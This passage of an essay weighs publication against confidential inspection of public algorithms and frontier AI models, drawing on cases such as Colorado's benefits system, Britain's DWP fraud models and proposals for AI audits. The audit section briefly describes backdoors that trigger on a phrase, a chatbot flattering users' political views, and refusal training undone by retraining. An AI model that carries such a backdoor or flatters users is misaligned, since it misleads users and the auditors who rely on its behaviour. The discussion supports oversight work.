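On Swire's grid the method belongs with military secrets, at least for now. Attackers could use it at once, while defenders would learn little, since they already know they should move to the new standards. The companies did disclose that the weaknesses exist and what to do about them, which helps defenders. In Pozen's terms, they turned a deep secret into a shallow one. A week earlier, outsiders had only rumours. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026), a mathematician's blog post of 28 November, discussed speculation that AI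 laboratories were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it, though the speculation turned out to be right.

The secrecy still has drawbacks. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so a bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that they did not say whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin signatures. It also reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the government's two notices of 2 December. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in its own notice, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both descriptions could be true if the danger is serious but some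 time away, but the public has no way to check. The government can question the companies, but the NSA also intercepts foreign communications and might benefit from a weakness that others don't know about.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, responded to the government's notices on 4 December, a day before the companies published their statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and researchers, and accepts that discoveries which threaten systems in use need careful disclosure. But it distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. It argues that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that no country or handful of companies can keep mathematics to itself. Goldwasser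 co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in public confidence in encryption, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Goldwasser's example of healthy openness was Anthropic's publication on 30 November of results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum cryptographic methods. The new attack described in those results would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist, so other researchers could examine it at little risk. Within a week, Anthropic published this cryptographic finding and withheld another, and the difference in how soon an attacker could use them would justify both choices.

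Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in support of continuing their research, on the grounds that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. By the same reasoning, withholding the method can only delay adversaries. That delay may be short, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. Its value depends on how quickly everyone else replaces the old cryptography, which they have to do without knowing which parts are weak.

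## The case for public disclosure

People who want AI systems opened to the public mean systems that affect particular people, such as the benefits model, and rarely have dangerous cryptographic discoveries in mind. They make four arguments, which rest on different premises and cover different systems.

### Code that works as law

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer, using income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another broke Colorado law by stopping food stamps for people with past drug problems. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

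Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that code that determines who gets benefits is in practice a rule, and that rules that bind the public should be public. An American agency that wants to change a rule normally has to publish a draft and invite comments. Programmers who mistranslate a rule into code also change it, but the public doesn't see a draft or learn of the change. Citron wanted vendors to release their source code and suggested that the federal government make its technology funding conditional on this. She allowed a possible exception for systems such as the "No Fly" list, where public safety might outweigh openness.

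*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (Boix Palop, 2026) makes the same argument about Spanish law. Boix Palop argues that a program that fixes an official decision in advance, or decisively influences it, functions as a regulation and should be published like one. Boix Palop admits that most Spanish scholars have rejected this view. Critics such as Huergo Lora think an algorithm is more like an administrative act, an official decision in a particular case. The classification matters because the state publishes regulations but normally sends an individual decision only to the person it concerns.

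The benefits model has features of both. Its threshold of 70 applies to every claimant, as a regulation would, while a score of 83 belongs to one person. But the law has never required agencies to publish every general instruction they give their staff. Claimants must know the income limit to comply with it, but they don't need to know how investigators choose whom to check. The code-as-law argument is therefore strongest for programs that calculate entitlements, like Colorado's, and weaker for programs that select people for investigation. The agency in the example weakens its case for secrecy by withholding payment during the check, because the score then affects what people receive.

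Citron's evidence counts against the reply, often made by agencies, that the program only advises and a person decides. Staff in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, and vast numbers were still wrong. She attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, quotes a federal judge who, in a case about Houston teachers, thought it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the school district's own score. She also cites a study of Kentucky judges who did depart from a risk score, but tended to do so when the score was right. An agency that says its staff decide should be able to show how often they overrule the program, and with what results.

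The argument for requiring government agencies to disclose their AI systems, however strong, does not extend to private chatbots. A benefits claimant cannot take her claim to another agency, and the state can enforce its decision against her, whereas a chatbot company has no such power over its users. *Transparency's AI Problem* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021) points out that open-records laws do not directly cover vendors, even those that supply public systems.

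### Contesting a decision

The second argument is that fairness requires people to be able to answer the case against them. The Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a prisoner named Rodríguez, whose parole board told him that a program called COMPAS had ranked him "high risk". Neither he nor the board knew how COMPAS had calculated the score, because the company that sold it considered the method a trade secret. By that standard, Rodríguez had no fair chance, because he could not tell whether the score rested on a mistake.

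The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has made this argument most fully for criminal cases, where she contends that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all (*Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, 2018). In *Law Enforcement Privilege* (2025), she states the premise as "You can't question a secret you haven't been told."

But this premise supports disclosure to Rodríguez, and perhaps to an expert working for him, not to the public. Wexler grants that publishing every police method would help some criminals escape, and she proposes that judges order disclosure in court under protective orders. Frank Pasquale, whose book *The Black Box Society* (2015) is a standard reference for critics of secret scoring, also stops short of calling for everything to be published. Bloch-Wehba cites the book for its "spectrum of disclosure" and places it among works that would trade some public knowledge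 for the individual's access. Citron's remedy for claimants is also private. She wants every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step in a decision, so that the agency can give the claimant reasons.

Bloch-Wehba objects that private disclosure informs only the people who receive it. She compares protective orders to silos, because recipients must keep the information from others who need it. The breathalyser maker Dräger, for example, gives its source code to defendants under such orders. When two defence experts described flaws in the code to a convention of drink-driving lawyers, the company accused them of defamation and of breaching the order. Individual litigants also have little reason to seek disclosure for the public's benefit. Many are poor, and a protective order or a settlement gets them what they need.

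Disabled people in Idaho who challenged the state's method of setting their Medicaid budgets turned down a protective order and insisted that everyone in the programme be able to see the method. Their position is hard to fault, because if each of several thousand people has a right to see the same formula, the state may as well publish it. The facts in each person's file can stay private, since nobody else needs them. The right to contest a decision therefore supports publishing a shared method more often than it first appears to, though publishing a system that looks for fraud could still help people game it.

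Bloch-Wehba adds that the public has its own interest in disclosure, separate from the defendant's. American courts hold bail and sentencing hearings in the open partly so that people can watch how judges use their power. When a judge relies on a secret score, the public cannot see part of the reasoning, even if the defendant has seen the code and is satisfied. Bloch-Wehba concludes that this may violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech and a free press.

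### Errors that outsiders find

A third argument for publication is quality control. Complex programs contain mistakes, their owners may lack the skill or motive to look for them, and outsiders will find some if they can look. Colorado is a good example of the first two points. Its contractor did not test whether the program applied the law correctly, and the state launched the system statewide after a twenty-day trial in a few counties. Citron thinks contractors will keep skipping tests unless required to run them, because contracts go to the lowest bidder.

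The evidence for the third premise is more complicated. Citron learned of the 900 rules from notes on errors that programmers had already found and corrected, not from source code. She had requested the program's decision tables under freedom of information law and received only these notes.

Something similar happened with BOSCO, Spain's electricity discount program. Civio, a Madrid non-profit, revealed significant errors in 2019, according to its page *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, but did not win the right to see the code until the Supreme Court ruled in 2025. Rejected applicants had complained to Civio. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), BOSCO automatically rejected one of them, a retired widow who qualified regardless of her income. Comparing her case with the regulations was enough to show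 that something was wrong.

These cases show that outside scrutiny is valuable, but not that it requires source code. The best reason to want the code as well is that complaints reveal only errors somebody notices. Citron warns that mistakes less dramatic than Colorado's are more likely to stay hidden. A program that underpays each claimant by £2 a week might never produce a complaint, but a reader of the code could spot the wrong figure.

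Someone does have to read the published code. *Transparent to whom*, an academic article about who should be able to see inside algorithms, concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. Civio litigated for six years, but most minor public programs will never attract a group that persistent. AI assistants have made it much easier to check a large program against the rules it should apply, so the audience for published code is probably larger than it was, but they don't help a group that lacks the time or money to act on what it finds.

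### What the public paid for

The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that promotes software anyone may use, study, share and improve, runs a campaign called "Public Money? Public Code!" The Foundation argues that software the public pays for should belong to the public. It also argues that public software affects people whether or not they use it, and that releasing it under a free licence gives them back some control over the administration.

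This argument covers more programs than the others, including those that make no decisions. One of the Foundation's Dutch volunteers asked for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates, because the app would not run on his devices. No one's benefits depended on the app, but taxpayers had presumably paid for it. The case ended with a ruling that the code should stay private.

However, an agency that buys a licence for a finished product has paid only to use it. Bloch-Wehba reports that, by default, some American states fully own the intellectual property in what they commission, while others take only a licence. She also notes that many vendors of decision systems sell mainly or solely to governments. In those cases the public has funded most of the product, and the vendor's claim that publication would destroy its market is weaker, although another agency might still copy the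 program without paying.

The argument is most useful before an agency signs a contract, when the agency can still demand the code, or at least refuse secrecy clauses, and pay the higher price the vendor may ask. A 2019 bill in Washington State proposed to ban non-disclosure provisions in contracts for automated decision systems. The argument is a poor basis for seizing code that a company licensed on the understanding that it would stay secret, and it does not apply to a chatbot that private investors financed.

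### Seeing and controlling

Some of the sharpest critics of transparency share its aims. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can therefore govern it. They set out ten limits to transparency. An organisation can hide an important page among hundreds of reams of paper. Disclosure can expose vulnerable people to harm. It also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, though not everyone has the time and expertise. Above all, disclosure changes little where nobody has the power to act on what it reveals.

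In Colorado, a Denver newspaper reported the wrongful treatment of cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007, almost two years after the error became public.

Ananny and Crawford would rather study how people, institutions and machines together produce a system's results than look inside the system. For the benefits model, that means asking how many investigators the agency employs, how long a check takes and what happens to a family in the meantime, none of which can be learned from the source code.

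A vendor would be wrong to quote them in defence of secrecy, because they show that disclosure is insufficient, not that it is useless. Hiding the threshold from an investigator does not help the investigator examine the wider system. In *Transparency's AI Problem*, Bloch-Wehba moved some way towards their view. She called for rethinking American law's reliance on disclosing agency records, and for new approaches that are independent of vendors and represent the people affected.

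### What to publish about a neural network

The Colorado errors were in readable rules, so a lawyer could compare the rule about cancer patients with the statute and see that they differed. The language model that writes summaries for the fraud investigators consists of billions of numbers, and publishing them would explain very little to a claimant. It would let researchers run and test the model, which is valuable, but it would also help people who want to misuse it.

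Boix Palop recognises that the comparison with regulations is less exact for machine learning, because even the programmers may be unable to predict a particular result. He thinks this calls for more disclosure, including the training data and all available technical parameters. The training data could reveal, for instance, that investigators had mostly checked people from a few districts. The parameters would be far less useful, and three other kinds of material would probably help more.

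The system prompt is the closest thing a language model has to a written rule. If an agency's prompt instructs the model to treat late replies as a sign of dishonesty, the agency has adopted a policy that appears in no regulation, and the code-as-law argument applies almost unchanged. People need no technical training to read the prompt and object to it. But models do not always follow their instructions, so the public also needs test results. These can be simple enough to understand without any knowledge of software. Citron cites a 2007 audit in Texas in which the benefits system got four out of six food stamp test cases wrong. Incident records, with personal details removed, would serve the same purpose as the correction notes in Colorado, especially if they gave the number of people affected and the date of the repair.

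The same material would be useful for a private chatbot, though only the argument about finding errors applies to most of its uses. That argument shows that disclosure is beneficial, but not that anyone has a right to it, so a legislature would have to weigh the benefit against the harm to the company. The harm is modest for test results and incident records, which are of little use to a competitor.

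Even Citron suggested that agencies might withhold the details of their test cases, because a vendor who knew them could program the right answers without fixing the faults. To let outsiders check the tests without this risk, an agency could publish the results immediately and release each set of test cases when it replaces them.

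## The case for inspection in confidence

An agency that publishes its test results now and its test cases later controls when people see the material, and it can also control who sees it. The commercial argument for secrecy is about keeping material from rivals, and the security argument is about keeping it from cheats, intruders and thieves, but neither group includes judges or regulators. If a judge or regulator reads the source code under a duty of confidentiality, someone outside the company can look for faults while the vendor keeps its secret. Supporters of confidential access think this would resolve most conflicts between secrecy and accountability.

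Frank Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society*, called the idea "qualified transparency", in which disclosures vary in how much they reveal, to whom, and how soon. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Ethics and self-regulation are not enough* presents it as a middle way that spares a company from publishing its whole business model but allows oversight of algorithms that significantly affect the public. The benefits agency, for example, could publish the model's error rates, show each claimant the facts that raised her score, and give the source code only to a regulator. It would then have to defend each refusal to disclose separately. The risk of gaming may justify hiding the threshold from claimants, but not from an auditor.

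Inspectors cannot use confidential access to examine a deep secret until the agency at least reveals that the model exists. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act already require some confidential access, but many designs for such access are still only proposals.

### What an auditor has to see

An auditor can learn a lot just by sending a system questions and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access and compares it with other kinds of access. The right-hand column applies each kind to the benefits agency's two models.

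| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own questions | Scoring invented claimants who differ only in disability |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Seeing how close a summary came to calling a claimant dishonest |
| White-box | The weights, with freedom to analyse and retrain the model | Searching the language model for hidden faults |
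| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Finding out whether the vendor knew of a fault before launch |

Vendors tend to favour black-box access. In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated.

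Google's argument is reasonable for a simple scoring model. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only about a million possible combinations of inputs (2 to the power of 20), and an auditor could test them all in minutes. A language model that reads whole case files has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones will cause problems. Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses tend to miss backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or pattern appears.

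With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of trying changes at random. The weights can also provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. Without the weights, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With them, the auditor can check whether anything in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing does, the model probably can't treat the two groups differently. The methods are still imperfect, and a capable model's activity will often distinguish the groups, in which case the check doesn't settle whether the model flatters them.

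Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have almost entirely undone that training by retraining models on a small number of examples. An auditor who tries this on a copy of the model can also find out which dangerous abilities remain, and what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Auditors need a vendor's documents most when they are investigating how people behaved. Internal test reports show what the vendor knew about a fault and what it did next, which auditors can't learn from the model's answers. The reports also save work, because an auditor who has read them can concentrate on what the vendor didn't test.

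*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit because the answers show how the actual system behaves. It also points out that deeper access carries more risk. Its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest, since calling black-box access a minimum leaves open when an auditor needs more. An auditor with black-box access can properly report that the scoring model flagged disabled claimants twice as often in tests, but should not certify that the language model has no hidden faults. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their access and methods.

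Vendors will worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their analyses on the vendor's servers without being able to copy the weights. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock copy of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Some calculations would still reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to rule on the vendor's objections to particular requests. Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do when they visit nuclear sites. Anyone who leaked information would face penalties under contracts and professional rules, as in financial auditing.

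Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. That is a fair reply to a vendor that trusts hundreds of engineers with its code but won't show it to two auditors. But a vendor has more control over its employees than over outside auditors, and the law may have to give it similar control over both.

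### Auditors and evaluators inside the laboratories

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose confidential inspection for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art. They argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in these companies, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Outsiders are also right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

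Under their plan, independent private auditors would interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, the use of computing power and governance records. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and an AI system might summarise anything too sensitive to show even them. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, since a company can change a model within days of an audit.

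Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor must take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best practice at the time they wrote, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible in January 2026, so a company might have been able to deceive its auditors even at the highest level available.

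An auditor might also go easy on the company that pays it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. But in Bovens's terms, even an honest auditor can only question and judge the company, which might face no consequences for a bad report unless a regulator, a customer or an insurer acted on it.

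In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation that would attach some consequences to inspection. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, government agencies or third parties they license would test frontier models for biology, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a model's release or its internal use by the company. Companies would disclose serious incidents and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Amodei also wants a defined procedure for blocking decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", so the regulator would be accountable too.

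Amodei would also require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Unlike ordinary auditors, who leave after an inspection, embedded evaluators stay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to employees. They are therefore better placed to notice what the company has left out of its documents.

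Anthropic has voluntarily begun to allow inspection in confidence. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but that security and commercial reasons prevent it from publishing everything. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies also voluntarily agreed to independent audits in September.

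The main weakness of these arrangements is that the company still controls much of the process. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A partner in a project that large may not be fully independent. If the company can also redact the report, readers may get the conclusions without the reasons. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

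The problem is not limited to Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposals for regulation left the measurement methods and assessing institutions far less developed than other parts of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei partly answered this in a later proposal by calling for binding law and warning against relying on self-regulation alone, but companies choose their own inspectors until a legislature acts.

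### Proof without disclosure

Confidential inspection requires the public to trust the inspector. Cryptography can reduce that need by letting people check certain facts about a secret rule for themselves. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Kroll, Huey and colleagues propose that an agency fix its rule in advance, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and later prove that each decision followed the rule. The rule stays hidden from people who would exploit it, such as tax cheats, but officials can't change it to suit a particular case.

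The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find another text that produces it. The benefits agency could not hash its threshold alone, because anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 to find the match. It would first add a long random number to the text and keep that number secret too. Cryptographers call the published string a commitment, because it binds the agency to the rule without revealing it.

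A toy example shows how an agency can then prove something about a hidden threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70.

1. Before using the model, the agency picks a long random number and hashes it, hashes the result, and continues until it has done this 30 times (100 − 70 = 30). It publishes only the thirtieth string.
2. A claimant scores 83 and the agency stops her payment. It sends her the thirteenth string.
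3. She hashes that string 17 times (100 − 83 = 17). Since 13 + 17 = 30, she arrives at the published string.
4. Had she scored 65, the agency would have needed a string that leads to the published one in 35 steps. Its chain has only 30, so it could not have produced one.

The claimant now knows that the threshold was no higher than 83 and that the agency set it before scoring her, but she does not know that it is 70.

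This toy version has gaps. The agency could secretly prepare a longer chain and use a lower threshold for people it dislikes, or ignore a friend who scored 90. The claimant also has to take her score of 83 on trust. The full method closes these gaps with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Let R be the whole rule, r the random number, C the published commitment, x the claimant's data and y the decision. The agency proves this statement:

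there exist R and r such that C = hash(R, r) and R(x) = y

The claimant's software checks the proof using C, x and y, without access to R. If the agency must produce a proof for every claimant, including those it did not flag, it can't apply a different rule to favored claimants.

The proof shows that the agency followed its rule, but not that the rule is fair. If R adds 40 points for living in a poor district, every proof will still be valid. The proof also doesn't show that the data are correct. If a claimant's file contains the wrong rent, the proof will be valid even though the decision is wrong.

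Proofs can address fairness only after somebody has defined it. *accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post about the same research, recommends that overseers decide which facts should hold whatever the input. Computer scientists call these facts invariants, and designers can build systems that let overseers check them. The agency might prove that ticking the disability box never changes a score. The rule could still penalise high transport costs, which many disabled people have, so a legislature or a court would have to decide whether that invariant was enough.

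Commitments also make ordinary inspection more reliable. A judge who receives the rule in confidence can hash it with the random number and compare the result with the string the agency published years earlier, so the agency can't pass off an altered version as the original. Kroll's summary of the method, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, describes the proofs as evidence for political, legal or social oversight after the fact.

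Other researchers have applied these tools to government surveillance. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes that judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to secret surveillance actions and prove that their conduct is consistent with them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further, letting the public check secret records against secret rules and preventing officials from back-dating entries. Even if the mathematics works, citizens would learn that officials had obeyed a law without learning its contents, which would make it hard for them to object to the law itself.

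Proofs also take much less computation for small models than for large ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system that lets auditors get answers to set questions about a model without seeing it, but it worked only for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The benefits agency could use such a system to check that its vendor had not quietly substituted a cheaper model, but not that the summaries were accurate. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Generating proofs for one summary in a hundred,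 chosen at random afterwards, would take roughly as much computation as producing all the summaries.

### When both sides have secrets

A regulator may also want to keep its test cases secret from the vendor because, as Citron noted, a vendor who knows them can program the right answers. The vendor may not want the regulator to hold its model weights. Both could encrypt their material and send it to a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer chip. The enclave decrypts the material, runs a program that both sides have approved, and releases only the agreed result, such as the error rates for disabled and non-disabled claimants. Before sending anything, both sides can check the chip's signed record of the program it is running.

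Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The agreed program must also limit what it reveals. A regulator who could ask unlimited questions might work out the threshold, and a vendor who saw the result of every test might work out the test cases. The arrangement suits questions that the parties can agree on beforehand, such as what the error rate is. It works less well for an exploratory audit, because the auditor wants to change the tests after seeing the first results, and each change needs new approval.

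Multi-party computation does something similar without a special chip. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* uses it to add up surveillance figures from different courts. Suppose three courts have issued 12, 5 and 9 secret orders. The first court splits its 12 into three parts, such as 71, 58 and 83, which add up to 212, or 12 if the hundreds are dropped. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other courts, which split their own numbers in the same way. Each court then adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 26, again dropping the hundreds, and no court has learned another's figure. A court could still enter a false number, which is a good reason to combine the method with published commitments.

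## Does disclosure help people cheat or attack a public system? Rulings on freedom of information

Few people who want to know how a public system works can arrange an audit or an encrypted test, so most write to the agency and ask. If the agency refuses on the grounds that the answer would help criminals, a tribunal or court may have to decide whether it would. Judges in Britain and Spain have ruled on such claims about several systems in recent years. Agencies gave similar warnings in these cases, but the results differed, and the judges' reasons show how much evidence of harm they expect an agency to produce.

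### What a British authority has to show

Section 31 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information if its release would harm law enforcement, or would be likely to. The exemption protects the prevention of crime, the collection of tax and the operation of immigration controls, among other things. An authority that relies on it has to get through three steps:

1. The harm must be to one of the interests that the exemption protects. Embarrassment to the authority doesn't count.
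2. Disclosure must cause the harm, and the harm must be "real, actual and of substance".
3. The harm must be likely enough.

An authority that argues disclosure "would" cause harm must show that the harm is more probable than not, while one that argues disclosure "would be likely to" cause harm must show a real and significant risk. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner's decisions, explained the difference in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). Meeting the lower standard is enough to engage the exemption, but the authority then has a weaker case in the public interest test. The tribunal applies that test to the circumstances when the authority answered the request, or should have answered it, so an authority can't improve its case by delaying its answer.

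The benefits agency in the earlier example could probably pass all three steps for keeping its threshold of 70 secret, if claimants can easily change their scores. It would fail the second step for its error rate among disabled claimants, because nobody can use an error rate to lower a score.

Information released under the Act goes to the whole world, and nobody can attach conditions to it. British tribunals therefore have to assume in every case that a fraudster will read whatever a campaigner receives.

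### Five assessments of fraud detection

In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs much of Britain's benefits system, for its data protection impact assessments of any profiling, machine learning or AI in its counter-fraud unit. These assessments set out the risks a project creates for the people whose data it uses, and how to reduce them. The DWP held five, one of which described its "Common Risk Engine" and a model for spotting fraud in advance payments. It refused to release any of them because it thought they would show fraudsters how its systems worked. In March 2026 the tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

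Hurfurt did get some of the material in the meantime. During the Commissioner's investigation, a case worker visited the DWP to read the documents and discuss redactions, and in February 2023 the department released redacted copies. At the hearing in May 2024, the Commissioner's lawyer questioned Mr Boundy, the DWP's former head of advanced analytics, in a closed session about the passages that set out each project's risks. Boundy agreed that a risk to the department's systems is different from a risk to a claimant's rights. The next morning the DWP said it had reconsidered, and it released the risk scores and some of the text. Most of the assessment of the advance payments model is now public.

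For two years, the department had withheld material that it later decided was safe to release. Both releases followed discussions with people who, unlike Hurfurt, could see the redacted text. The First-tier Tribunal acknowledged that he had to argue "by inference and with reference to principle". This is good evidence that confidential inspection can make publication work better, even when the requester loses.

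The tribunal sorted the remaining redactions into five groups and found that the exemption covered all of them.

| Withheld | How criminals might use it | Harm from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical security measures | To get round the department's cyber defences | Would occur |
| Names of staff and teams | To target staff, or make a phishing message more convincing | Likely |
| What each team does | To avoid its checks | Would occur |
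| What each project covers, and when it began | To switch to benefits that nobody is watching | Likely |
| Risk assessments | Explained mainly in a closed decision | Likely |
| How the department shares data, and how often | To choose better targets | Would occur |

The tribunal assessed the names and functions of teams separately, although they belong to a single group. Nobody disputed the technical measures or the names of individual staff, and Hurfurt accepted that the DWP should keep its cyber defences secret.

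### The mosaic and the missing tiles

Much of the tribunal's reasoning depends on the mosaic effect, the harm that can arise when somebody combines disclosures that look harmless separately. For example, the date of an assessment is useless to a criminal on its own, but together with the subject of the project, it may reveal how far the project has got and what software it uses. The tribunal added that it should not assume readers have only public sources, because a criminal may also hold information obtained by subterfuge.

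This is a fair account of how intelligence gathering works, but it could justify withholding almost anything, because any detail might be the missing piece and nobody outside a criminal gang knows which pieces the gang already has. The First-tier Tribunal did impose one limit. When the DWP argued that releasing these assessments would encourage requests for others, the tribunal replied that the department should deal with those requests when they arrived. It also noted that the DWP keeps no register of what it has already released under the Act. Without one, the department can't easily judge which further detail would complete the picture.

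The direct evidence of harm was thin. The department produced press reports of two prosecutions, both later than the request. In one, seven people had made false claims with stolen and hijacked identities. In the other, five people had obtained £53.9 million between October 2016 and May 2021 by submitting fake documents and retrying rejected claims until the department paid. The tribunal found no suggestion in either case that the fraudsters had used the department's data or knowledge of how it processed data.

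The larger fraud shows that a determined group can learn by trial and error what a secret system lets through, so secrecy did not protect the department from them. But secrecy may still have helped, because a group that knew the checks in advance might have needed fewer attempts and attracted less attention.

In the closed session, the tribunal asked for examples of criminals exploiting information that came from the department. Christine Caine, a witness, described criminals exchanging information for use in fraud, but she did not know whether any of it was unpublished information about DWP systems, because another team dealt with that. Boundy also had limited knowledge of specific cases. The tribunal gave the department's own opinion no significant weight. It relied instead on what it called common sense, reasoning that a thief will choose the street without a camera.

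The analogy works for the list of benefits under special scrutiny, because a gang that read the list could claim a different benefit. It is less persuasive for an assessment of how a model might harm claimants. The closed decision may contain stronger evidence on that point, but only the department, the Commissioner and the tribunal can know.

### Who else was watching

In weighing the public interest, the First-tier Tribunal then accepted that people have a strong interest in knowing how the state profiles them. It also criticised the DWP's published privacy notice as inadequate and potentially confusing, which strengthened the case for disclosure. It weighed this against the cost of benefit fraud, which the department estimated at £6.3 billion for the previous year, and the risk that criminals would steal claimants' data. It also thought that disclosure would teach the public little about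 AI, bias or automated decisions, because most of the hidden text had little to do with them.

The tribunal partly blamed the way the documents were written. It thought that much of their content did not belong in a data protection assessment, and that they mixed up risks to claimants with risks to computer systems. Because separating the two would now leave a meaningless text, the department's poor drafting helped it keep more secret. But the tribunal rejected agencies' frequent argument that officials would write less if they expected the public to read it. It said that officials should not water down a document at the expense of their other legal duties, or to avoid accountability.

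The tribunal also pointed out that the Information Commissioner regulates the DWP's use of data and the National Audit Office audits the department. In its view, those mechanisms, not freedom of information law, provide the framework for making the DWP comply with its duties. But the Commissioner had argued against Hurfurt in this case, and the open judgment does not describe either body inspecting the fraud models beyond the case worker's visit. Oversight by another body is a good reason to withhold a document only if that body checks what the requester is worried about.

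### Marriage checks and the missing five criteria

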